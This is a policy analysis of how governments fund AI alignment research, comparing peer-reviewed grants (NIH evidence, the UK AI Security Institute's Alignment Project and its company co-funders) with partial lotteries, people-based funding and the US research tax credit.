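Panels usually meet to discuss proposals. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) found that discussion increased agreement within panels but did not bring different panels closer to one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel and −0.05 between different panels. Someone who observed only one meeting would probably have thought the process more reliable than it was.

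The largest recent study is slightly more encouraging. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of the reviews. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7, and their scores differed from the application's mean by 0.57 points on average. Because scores bunched around 5, half a point could move an application a long way up or down the ranking.

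Hesselberg and colleagues also estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. For a single review, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews raises reliability because individual errors partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The funders used an average of three to five reviewers per application, which gave a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. They would need 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

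Stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few harsh or careless reviewers would do little to reduce it. Experts whom the funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured reviews would help only a little.

Reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at identifying the best ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. This matters for the break-even calculation because a panel can be twice as likely to approve a sound proposal as an unsound one just by rejecting the obviously flawed ones, even if it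 ranks the rest in the wrong order.

### Whether scores predict results

Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the best-known test of NIH review in 2015, using more than 130,000 grants that the agency funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH converts each committee's scores into percentiles, where lower is better. Li and Agha tested whether grants with better scores had better results than others from the same committee and year, after adjusting for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution.

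*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) summarises Li and Agha's finding that NIH reviewers' scores predicted how well grants turned out. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Scores predicted the most highly cited papers particularly well, which counts against the idea that reviewers only like safe work. But Li and Agha studied only funded grants, so they couldn't tell whether NIH had rejected brilliant proposals.

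Fang and colleagues reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Many of the older grants had scores too poor to be funded today, when NIH rarely funds anything below the top 20% and some of its institutes stop near the top 10%, so Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If you picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

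The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. In Fang and colleagues' data, each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. A grant at the 5th percentile would therefore receive about 96 more citations on average than one at the 15th, which is a substantial difference given that the median grant received only about 128. Scores explain little of the variation because grants with the same score differ enormously, so scores are nearly useless for predicting how one project will turn out. But a funder that makes thousands of grants cares more about the average.

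Some of that 96-citation gap is probably spurious. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while competition pushed funded grants towards better scores. Newer grants would therefore have had both better scores and more citations, regardless of the reviewers' skill. Li and Agha avoid this problem by comparing grants from the same year. But much of the scores' predictive power seems to come from the very best ones, around the top 2%, and *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* raises the possibility that even this is due to fame, which could bring scientists both better scores and more citations.

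All of these studies rely on output that researchers can count. An alignment paper can attract hundreds of citations because it is easy to build on, while a result that stops a dangerous deployment may attract very few. Reviewers who are moderately good at predicting citations might be better or worse at predicting which research will improve safety.

### What grants return on average

Counting what grant holders produce doesn't show how much grants help, because good researchers in promising fields would produce a lot anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, addressed this problem by using the element of luck in how NIH allocates money. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of score until its budget runs out. Suppose two research areas each have ten applications close to the cutoff, and by chance seven from the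 first area score just above it but only three from the second do. The first area gets extra money for reasons that have little to do with its scientific promise.

The researchers then linked grants to the papers they supported, and the papers to company patents that cited them. They also counted patents in related areas that didn't cite NIH research, to check whether public money had displaced private work. An extra $10 million for a research area led to a net 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two to three grants. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

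This works out at about $3.7 million of public money per patent. If the average patent is worth more than that to society, after subtracting what companies spend on developing it, the grants pay off even before counting research that helps people without leading to a patent. But the average is hard to estimate because a few patents are extremely valuable and most are worth little. Ouellette (2018), in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, notes that the return to society could be much higher than estimates based on patents' market value if, for instance, companies often build on research they don't cite, or lower if patents cite papers that didn't influence them. She puts more trust in the findings that patenting increased and that there was no measurable displacement.

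The study's design also helps separate how well reviewers rank proposals from whether the funding produces results. It relies on chance differences in funding among applications near the cutoff, where reviewers have the most trouble telling projects apart, and extra money there still led to patents. A programme can evidently be productive even if its reviewers rank borderline proposals poorly, at least if most of the proposals in that range are good.

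*NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) reports Azoulay, Li and Bhaven Sampat's finding that just over 8% of more than 365,000 NIH grants led directly to a patent. Basic research did about as well as applied research. This 8% is not comparable to the 10% break-even rate, so it doesn't show that NIH grants lose money. A grant can be very valuable without producing a patent of its own, because companies may patent something that builds on its results years later.

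Evidence on grants to small companies is mixed. *What impact do government grants have on small tech firms?* (Ouellette, 2018) describes a study of NASA's small-business research grants. Companies with one to five employees were twice as likely to produce patents if they had a grant, and they produced twice as many. The researchers argued that NASA's choice of winners was unlikely to explain the difference. They found no such effect for larger companies.

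Kremer cites several studies that found strong positive returns on both public and private R&D, with substantially higher returns on private R&D. The difference supports his view that companies choose research more carefully. It would also be expected if governments deliberately fund work that companies turn down because its benefits are slow, scattered or hard to measure.

It is unclear how well any of this applies to alignment. NIH can draw reviewers from a large, established field, and drug companies have strong reasons to patent what they build on its research. An alignment programme would have fewer experienced reviewers, and much of its value might come from preventing accidents. It could do as much good per dollar as NIH but leave far less evidence of it.

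### Programme managers with discretion

An agency can hire an expert to seek out researchers, choose projects and stop the ones that aren't working, instead of following a committee's ranking. The US defence research agency DARPA works roughly like this. The expert can back an idea that a committee would disagree about, and can act quickly when the first results arrive, which would address Kremer's complaint that public programmes are hard to shut down.

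About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data were exceptions that NIH funded despite scores worse than the 50th percentile, which would normally have ruled them out. Encouragingly, these grants tended to do better than their scores would suggest. Smaller exceptions are more common. Fang and colleagues cite a government audit in which 13% of the main NIH project grants between 2003 and 2007 had scores worse than the usual cutoff.

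Still, the grants that did so well were few, and NIH staff had presumably seen something special in each one. Picking a few exceptions from thousands of reviewed applications is a different job from choosing a whole portfolio. The USAID malaria programme gave one director great influence, which he used to override correct advice. An agency could let managers depart from the reviewers' ranking but require them to publish their reasons, and have someone independent check where the money goes. The publication rule alone might have stopped the second malaria grant, since the director had misreported what the experts said.

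### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can recognise bad proposals but can't rank the good ones, a funder could use them only to screen out the bad ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and the agency then choose among those at random or according to its own priorities. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. *Research Funding* (2016), their longer case for a modified lottery, adds two earlier studies of NIH grants, one of over 400 renewals and one of 1,492 grants, which also found that scores had little power to predict productivity. According to Biocompare, the disagreement between reviewers in Pier's experiment led to a similar recommendation.

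A lottery would save reviewers from weighing tiny differences between applications. It would also make favouritism harder, at least among the applications that reach the draw. Because only chance would separate the winners from the losers, the funder could learn what its grants had achieved by later comparing the two groups. With an ordinary ranking, that comparison needs something like the Azoulay team's elaborate method.

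A random draw discards whatever useful information the scores contain. Suppose a funder can afford half of the applications between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. If it funds the half with the better scores, their average percentile will be about four points better than in a random draw. At Li and Agha's average rate, the random draw would lose roughly 6% or 7% of citations. For the most highly cited papers, the loss would be about 10%. If Fang and colleagues are right that scores in this range contain almost no signal, the loss would be close to zero.

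A loss of a few per cent might be acceptable if it makes reviews cheaper, but the case for lotteries is weaker if nearly all of a programme's value comes from one or two extraordinary projects. A funder can limit that risk by awarding grants to the few proposals that most excite reviewers and drawing lots among the rest. The argument for lotteries so far rests mainly on the weakness of peer review. It would be stronger with a direct comparison of the research that lotteries and panels choose.

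### Funding people instead of projects

A funder can also choose a researcher, pay for several years of work and let them decide what to study. This suits research whose path nobody can predict. Under a project grant, a scientist who finds something unexpected may have to finish the original plan or ask permission to change it. The funder also has to judge only the researcher, rather than each idea.

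Li and Agha found that a review score 10 percentile points worse went with about 20% fewer citations. After they adjusted for applicants' publication histories, the gap was 15%. So some of the information in the scores was already in the applicant's CV, but most of it wasn't. A funder that looked only at past work would miss information that reviewers get from reading the proposal.

The results of the two kinds of grant are hard to compare, because a funder that picks outstanding scientists will see outstanding work whatever the terms of its grants. A fair comparison would need equally accomplished scientists on both kinds.

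Choosing people may also strengthen the advantage of already well-known researchers. That is a particular problem in a young field, where many people with good ideas haven't had time to build a record. A government that wanted to fund alignment researchers this way could offer newcomers a year or two of modest support and extend it for those whose work looks promising. Reviewers would then have some research to judge, but they would still have to agree on what good alignment research looks like.

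## Public grants for alignment research

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received over 800 applications for alignment research and funded about 60 of them, partly with money from AI companies. In 2025 the institute had to compare proposals from mathematicians, economists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists in a field with few settled standards.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

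The UK AI Security Institute writes the research agenda and organises it into questions for particular disciplines, running roughly from theory to experiments. It also accepts proposals outside the agenda and refers applicants to lists of ideas by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Some topics get much more detail than others, largely because the institute or its collaborators have already worked on them. The institute tells applicants not to treat the extra detail as a sign of importance, but an applicant could reasonably guess that a proposal on a detailed topic will get a sympathetic reviewer.

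The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the process for the first round:

1. Researchers at a university, nonprofit or company submit an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget.
2. The institute scores it on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use, and whether the team can deliver.
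3. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks developing a full proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert whom the institute assigns to them.
4. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses the full proposals. Each funder may also review and score them by its own criteria.
5. Winners sign a funding agreement, report on milestones and submit a final report.

The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those.

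Most of the selection therefore took place at the first stage, based on about 1,200 words per applicant. There was a week between the deadline and the shortlist, or an average of more than 110 applications a day. That may be enough time to reject irrelevant or obviously weak proposals, which reviewers tend to do well. But it leaves little time to understand an unusual idea from someone outside the field, the kind of applicant the institute particularly wanted to attract.

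The four weeks with a sponsor probably help newcomers most, since they may have a good idea but not know how to connect it to AI safety. The sponsor may grow attached to the proposal, so it makes sense to keep sponsors off the final panel.

### What the grants pay for

Besides their cash awards of £50,000 to £1 million, some projects could get computing credits, advice from the institute's researchers, or investment from private funders. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the computing support was £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. Split equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, but a mathematician may need almost none and an experimental team could use far more.

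The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, so a team has to cover its salaries and other costs first. A large university can do this easily, but a new nonprofit might struggle. The institute can pay in advance in exceptional cases.

The institute describes three of the funded projects in some detail. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. A team including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what happens when a designer makes a system forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier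 to steer a model towards safe behaviour.

These look closer to project C than to project A in the earlier example, because a company seems unlikely to earn its money back on a theory of how AI systems should forget. The Stanford project is less clear-cut, since the team will also test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance.

The institute's other grant schemes include the Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for AI safety and security more broadly, including work on cyberattacks and misuse. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, proposals to that fund should offer research that would not otherwise occur. This is a direct test of additionality, though it is hard to enforce. The Alignment Project's five criteria don't include such a test.

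### No second round in 2026

When the UK government announced the awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Its page on the fund listed the number and value of the awards but no research findings. The projects had been public for only six months, so the lack of findings is weak evidence about their quality.

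In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. But the list of Budget items in *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, has no separate line for outside alignment grants. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, says the Budget's new AI security money will pay for tests of frontier AI, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

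The institute could still pay for another round from its general budget, and its own assessment suggests that the research is needed. In November 2026, it wrote to the prime minister that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

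Gaps between grant rounds can do damage even if total spending stays the same. A physicist who becomes interested in alignment after the deadline has nothing to apply for and may go back to physics. A team with an 18-month grant has to start looking for its next grant without knowing whether the fund will still exist.

### Other public funders

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) contributes to the Alignment Project, but its programme directors normally design their own programmes and choose the projects, much as DARPA's managers do. This makes it easier to pursue one ambitious idea, while the Alignment Project spreads its money over many. The US National Science Foundation relies mainly on outside peer review, so it has to deal with reviewers who disagree. Canada supports the Alignment Project through its AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research,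 so it can back alignment research without running a separate competition for every grant.

The UK institute's US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. If the US centre spent all of it on grants of the Alignment Project's average size, it could fund 16 or 17 projects, with nothing left for staff or testing. The National Science Foundation and defence agencies may also fund alignment research, so total US public spending on alignment could be higher.

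### How far specialists agree

In alignment, one specialist may think a research area is essential while another thinks it has no bearing on the systems that companies will build. By contrast, medical reviewers argue about which cancer drug is most promising, but rarely about whether a cure would be useful.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to measure which research areas specialists favour. They divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, mostly people who had written key papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, about one in ten. Roughly half of those who gave their background were academics.

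Respondents rated two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

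| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |

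Forecasting was the top-ranked area, but only three people rated its importance. If a fourth had given it a 3, its promise score would have fallen to 19.13, tying it for fourth. The results for monitoring agents and detecting hidden capabilities are more reliable. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank.

Respondents generally liked practical work on testing and monitoring, and the five areas they disagreed about least all involved evaluation, monitoring or detection. They disagreed most about how to build safety mechanisms. This is a problem for the Alignment Project because both of its research goals call for such mechanisms.

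Theoretical research ranked poorly in the survey. Some of the lowest-ranked areas dealt with the mathematics of how training methods settle on one solution instead of another. The institute's reviewers thought the Stanford project on predictable training was worth funding, though it seems to address a closely related question. They may have been mistaken, or willing to wait longer than two years for results. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's definition of tractability counts against slow research.

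The survey also doesn't show whether specialists would agree on how to divide a budget. Respondents chose the areas they knew about and rated about ten each on average. An interpretability researcher might give interpretability a 5 and never rate agent monitoring, while an expert on monitoring does the reverse. Both areas would then score highly even if the two researchers thought each other's work was useless. Because responses were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own research.

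All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both importance and tractability. This is some evidence that worthwhile projects exist to fund, but few specialists were likely to say that nothing in their own field was worth $10 million.

The Alignment Project's awards were also much smaller than the $10 million investments in the survey. At the exchange rate in early 2026, the average award was worth about $600,000 and the entire £27 million fund about $36 million, enough to invest $10 million in each of three areas. A respondent who expected $10 million to produce measurable progress might have expected very little from $600,000.

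### No clinical trial for alignment

Alignment research can be harder for funders to evaluate than medical research, where they can eventually check whether patients live longer. An alignment funder may be paying to prevent an accident that would be rare anyway, in a system that doesn't exist yet. If no accident happens, the research may have worked, or the danger may never have been real.

The institute will check each final report to see whether the project delivered what the team and the institute agreed on. This can catch a team that did very little with the money. But a team could publish every paper it promised without making any AI system safer, and another could abandon its original plan after discovering something more important.

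The institute could learn more by following up the 41 shortlisted applicants who didn't get a grant. The grants probably made little difference if most of these applicants did the same research with other money, but probably did matter if most dropped their projects. The comparison would be imperfect because the panel presumably funded the proposals it liked best, but it would be fairly cheap and wouldn't require anyone to define success in alignment.

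Reviewers also have less evidence for judging an applicant's past work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. None of the alignment safety case research it cites had been through formal peer review, probably because people working on frontier AI operate on short timescales. The Alignment Project let applicants list preprints and products among their five most relevant outputs, which is sensible in such a field, but its reviewers then had to judge the quality of that work themselves, as well as the new proposal.

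### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

Many of the leading alignment experts work for AI companies, used to work for them, or run organisations that might apply for public grants. The UK AI Security Institute advertises that its staff include senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist and the head of Redwood Research.

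Bengio also sits on the board, and LawZero, which he founded, won one of the grants. Board members don't necessarily choose the winners, and the institute may have kept him out of this decision. But when it announced the award, it named him as LawZero's founder and didn't mention his board seat or explain how it had handled the conflict of interest.

Another example comes from AI security, which covers threats such as hacking and model theft. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for that field, work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments. They disclose that several of the recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. A government therefore can't treat an expert agenda as a neutral list of what the public needs. The recommendations may still be right, since people often start companies to work on problems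 they think are important.

Grant review panels should probably include some people from AI companies, since a fund that excludes anyone with such ties might end up with reviewers who have never worked on a frontier model. For a project on the economics of AI agents, an economist could judge the theory, and someone from an AI company could explain, without needing a vote, whether the assumptions resemble real systems.

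### A seven-month wait

The institute opened the fund on 30 July 2025 and planned to tell applicants the outcome by 19 November. The public announcement came in February 2026, almost seven months after the launch. Some applicants may have heard earlier, but they still needed time to sign agreements and hire people.

Priorities can change quickly. O'Brien and colleagues closed their survey in March 2025, and when they published it in May, they warned that new problems had already emerged with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

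Delay tends to matter more for experiments than for theory. If a team proposes to test a monitor on a particular AI agent, developers may have replaced the agent before the grant arrives. A mathematician trying to prove something about any system that learns from rewards can probably wait. A slow fund should therefore favour theory or let experimental teams change their plans without reapplying. The Alignment Project's regular contact between teams and sponsors could make such changes easier, if sponsors are willing to approve them.

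### OpenAI's £5.6 million

The Alignment Project began with over £15 million and grew to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the increase, and Microsoft was among the other new backers. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had supported the fund from the start.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" the fund could support, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. If that is right, the institute had found more good projects than it could afford.

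At the average award of £450,000, OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost roughly another £18 million, but it is unclear how many of those the reviewers thought were worth funding. We know even less about the 700 or so that the institute rejected at the first stage, so a low success rate by itself doesn't show that good proposals went unfunded.

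The survey weakly supports the idea that money was scarce. Of the 31 respondents who prioritized the top-ranked areas on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people. The institute's staffing may also limit the number of grants, because each shortlisted applicant needs a sponsor for four weeks. Doubling the number of grants would therefore take more experts as well as more money.

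OpenAI's claim that it didn't influence the selection is plausible for the first round, because the company joined late. But Anthropic and Amazon were already funders when the institute published the rule that let each funder score applications by its own criteria. They may not have used that right, and the published guidance doesn't specify how much a funder's scores would count.

Suppose a team proposes to test whether a funder's chatbot deceives its users. If the company gave the proposal a low score, an outsider couldn't tell whether it thought the method was poor, feared bad publicity, or both. Even if companies don't score proposals, officials who hope for another £5.6 million might hesitate to fund a project that would embarrass the donor, and applicants might avoid proposing one.

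The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that government-funded projects get a standard agreement, but other funders may set different terms. A company funding a project could ask to see results before publication, and a researcher who needs the money might accept.

The government could deal with most of this by asking companies to pay into a common pool before applications open and to give up any role in scoring. It could also use the same funding agreement for every project, with a guaranteed right to publish. Some companies might contribute less under those conditions. But OpenAI itself argues that the field needs independent teams to test ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, and a company that agrees should be willing to fund research it wouldn't have chosen.

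## How a research tax credit works and how much research it adds

The Alignment Project took almost seven months to choose and announce about 60 projects. Under a research tax credit, companies choose the projects, and the government influences them almost entirely through its rules on which costs qualify and how much of those costs it pays back. The US credit has a headline rate of 20%, but an extra dollar of research spending usually earns a company much less than 20 cents.

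### Which research qualifies

In its *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adds detail to the basic requirements. Substantially all of the work must be part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality. The costs must also count as domestic research expenses under the tax code. A company applies these requirements separately to each product, process or piece of software it is developing.

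Work on making AI systems more reliable fits this language well. Testing three ways of stopping a coding agent from deleting files, to see which works best, would probably qualify. The company has to connect the research to something it will sell or use, so mathematical research on systems that nobody plans to build might not qualify.

The credit also excludes social science, research done abroad, research that someone else funds, and work done after commercial production begins. The social science exclusion could rule out some of the economics research that the Alignment Project supports. The exclusion for work after commercial production begins makes it doubtful that a company could claim the credit for studying a model it has already released.

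The credit covers wages, supplies, rented computers and part of what the company pays outside researchers. Wages made up 70% of qualifying costs in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. Buildings, equipment, overheads and staff benefits don't count, and by one estimate these make up a quarter to a half of business research spending. Because equipment is excluded, an AI company gets no credit for buying chips for its own data centre. Rented computers can qualify if they are on somebody else's premises and the company isn't their operator or primary user. Ordinary cloud computing should therefore qualify, but renting a whole data centre for the company's exclusive use might not.

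If a company pays an outside lab to do the research, usually only 65% of the payment counts toward the credit. A 14% credit is then worth 9.1% of the payment, which gives the company a modest reason to keep alignment research in-house.

### From research spending to a credit

Companies can calculate the US credit in two ways. For the regular 20% credit, the base is a fixed percentage of the company's average sales over the previous four years. For the oldest companies, that percentage comes from their ratio of research spending to sales between 1984 and 1988. A newer company starts at 3% and gradually moves to a percentage based on its own early years, up to a maximum of 16%. The base is always at least half of the current year's research spending.

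The simplified credit ignores sales:

1. Take the company's average qualifying spending over the previous three years.
2. Halve it to get the base.
3. Subtract the base from this year's qualifying spending.
4. Multiply the result by 14%.

A company that had no qualifying spending in at least one of those three years gets 6% of this year's spending instead.

The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an established company that spends $55 million on qualifying research in 2022. It averaged about $58 million a year over the previous three years, so its base is half that, or $29 million. Its credit is 14% of the remaining $26 million, or about $3.6 million. The regular method would give it $2.5 million.

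The company gets $3.6 million even though it has just cut its research spending from $60 million to $55 million. The credit is officially for "increasing research activities", but under the simplified method a company qualifies as long as its spending exceeds half of its recent average.

Companies can't take the full credit and also deduct the full cost of the research. They either reduce their deduction by the amount of the credit or take the credit at 15.8% instead of 20%. The two options are worth the same to a company that pays tax at 21%. With a $1 million credit, giving up $1 million of deductions adds $210,000 to the tax bill, and choosing the lower rate reduces the credit by $210,000. Under the simplified method, the lower rate is about 11.1% instead of 14%.

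Because of the base, the average payment is well below any of these rates. US companies claimed $12.6 billion in credits in 2014 on $227 billion of qualifying research, or 5.6%.

### The deduction restored in 2025

From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs over five years instead of taking it immediately. A tax law passed in July 2025 restored the immediate deduction for tax years beginning after 2024 by adding section 174A to the tax code. Companies can also deduct any domestic research costs from 2022 to 2024 that they have not yet deducted, according to *Full expensing of domestic research permanent under OBBBA*, a summary by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. They still have to spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. A US company would get neither the credit nor the immediate deduction for the work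 of an alignment team in London.

A company that spends $100 million on research saves $21 million in tax by deducting it, whether it takes the deduction at once or in instalments. Under the 2022 rules, a company could deduct 10% in the first year and the rest over the next five. At a 10% discount rate, those savings were worth about $16.7 million when the company did the research, about $4.3 million less than if it had deducted everything immediately.

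*Bad breaks* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) reports that research deductions saved US corporations $69 billion in 2021, compared with $32 billion for the credit. Most of the $69 billion comes from treating research like other business costs, which companies can also deduct. The advantage for research is that companies can deduct it immediately, although its results may last for years. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that, when the credit and the deduction of interest are included, research is the most favoured kind of investment in the federal tax code, with a tax rate below zero.

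### From a lower cost to more research

A credit can lead to more research by making research cheaper. In a lecture for young economists, Van Reenen (2022), in *R&D Tax Credits*, gives this formula for how the tax system changes the cost:

tax price = (1 − D) / (1 − τ)

Here τ is the corporate tax rate, and D is the tax a company saves per dollar of research, from deductions and credits combined. The formula divides by 1 − τ because the company also pays tax on whatever the research earns. With an immediate deduction and no credit, D equals τ and the tax price is 1, so taxes neither encourage nor discourage research. Adding the 15.8% credit raises D to 0.21 + 0.158 = 0.368, and the tax price falls to 0.632 / 0.79 = 0.8. The credit therefore cuts the cost of research by the full 20% if all of the spending earns it.

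The other number needed is the responsiveness of research, which economists call its elasticity: the percentage by which research rises when its cost falls by 1%. For a small credit on all research spending:

extra research ≈ responsiveness × credit rate × existing research

Suppose companies do $100 million of research and the government introduces a 10% credit on all of it. If the responsiveness is 1, they do about $10 million more. The credit on the new total of $110 million costs the government $11 million in revenue, so it gets about 91 cents of extra research for each dollar.

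The $11 million goes to the companies and isn't lost to society, so that ratio doesn't settle whether the credit is worthwhile. But raising the money elsewhere does cause harm, which comes to $3.3 million at the illustrative 30 cents per dollar used earlier for grants. The extra projects are also worth slightly less to the companies than they cost. The shortfall averages 5%, or $0.5 million in total, if the projects' values to the companies are spread evenly between 90 cents and $1 per dollar spent. To justify the credit, the extra $10 million of research would therefore have to be worth at least $3.8 million to other people.

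| Responsiveness | Extra research | Lost revenue | Extra research per dollar of lost revenue | Spillover needed per dollar of extra research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | $1.5 million | $10.15 million | $0.15 | $2.08 |
| 0.4 | $4 million | $10.4 million | $0.38 | $0.83 |
| 1 | $10 million | $11 million | $0.91 | $0.38 |
| 2 | $20 million | $12 million | $1.67 | $0.23 |

If companies respond weakly, the credit can still pay off, but only if the extra research has very large spillovers.

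### When last year's spending sets the base

In the main example, $10 million of the $11 million pays for research that companies would have done anyway. If the government paid the 10% only on spending above $100 million, companies would have the same reason to add $10 million of research, and the credit would cost the government $1 million. This is a strong argument for an incremental credit, but nobody outside a company knows what it would have spent without the credit.

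Using last year's spending as the base would give a growing company little reason to add research, although the Congressional Research Service suggests it would reward annual increases and avoid the drawbacks of the current formulas. Under a 25% credit on spending above last year's level, a company whose research grows every year gets 25 cents for spending an extra dollar this year. That dollar also raises next year's base by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At a 10% discount rate, losing 25 cents next year is like losing 22.7 cents today, so the company gains only 2.3 cents, the value of a one-year, interest-free loan of 25 cents.

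A company whose research spending is below last year's level may have even less reason to spend more, because an extra dollar earns no credit now and could reduce next year's credit. Companies can also gain by bunching their spending. A company that spends a steady $100 million a year gets nothing, while one that alternates between $50 million and $150 million does the same amount of research and collects $25 million every other year.

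The original US credit of 1981 had a similar flaw. It paid 25% of spending above a base, which was the firm's average spending over the previous three years, so an extra dollar raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. The simplified credit uses half of the three-year average as its base, so an extra dollar raises the base by a sixth of a dollar a year. The Congressional Research Service gives this increase as a third of a dollar, which leaves out the halving.

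| Credit, for a company with growing research | Earned now on an extra dollar | Lost later, in today's money | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% above last year's spending | 25 cents | 22.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
| 25% above the three-year average (1981) | 25 cents | 20.7 cents | 4.3 cents |
| 14% above half of the three-year average | 14 cents | 5.8 cents | 8.2 cents |
| 20% regular credit, when the base is half of current spending | 10 cents | none | 10 cents |
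| 20% regular credit, when the base is higher than that | 20 cents | none | 20 cents |

These figures leave out the reduced deduction, which would lower them all by about a fifth. The Congressional Research Service also discusses averaging over five years instead of three, but that would raise the simplified credit's figure only from 8.2 cents to 8.7.

For a company that spends a steady $100 million a year on research, the simplified formula also saves the government only $1.2 million a year compared with a flat credit that gives the same incentive. The simplified formula costs $7 million a year, while a flat 8.2% credit on all research spending would cost $8.2 million and be much easier to calculate.

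Fast-growing AI companies can end up choosing the credit that gives them less incentive to do more research. Suppose a young company spends $1 billion on qualifying research this year, after averaging $400 million over the previous three, and its sales have averaged $2 billion. Three per cent of sales is $60 million, so the minimum base of $500 million applies and its regular credit is $100 million. The simplified method gives it 14% of $800 million, or $112 million. The company would choose the simplified credit because it is larger, even though another dollar of research would earn it 8.2 cents under that method and about 10 cents under the regular one.

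### How companies have responded

Researchers can't just compare companies that face high and low credit rates. A company with a promising idea will spend more on research, which changes its base and therefore its credit rate. The credit then appears to cause a change in spending that would have happened anyway.

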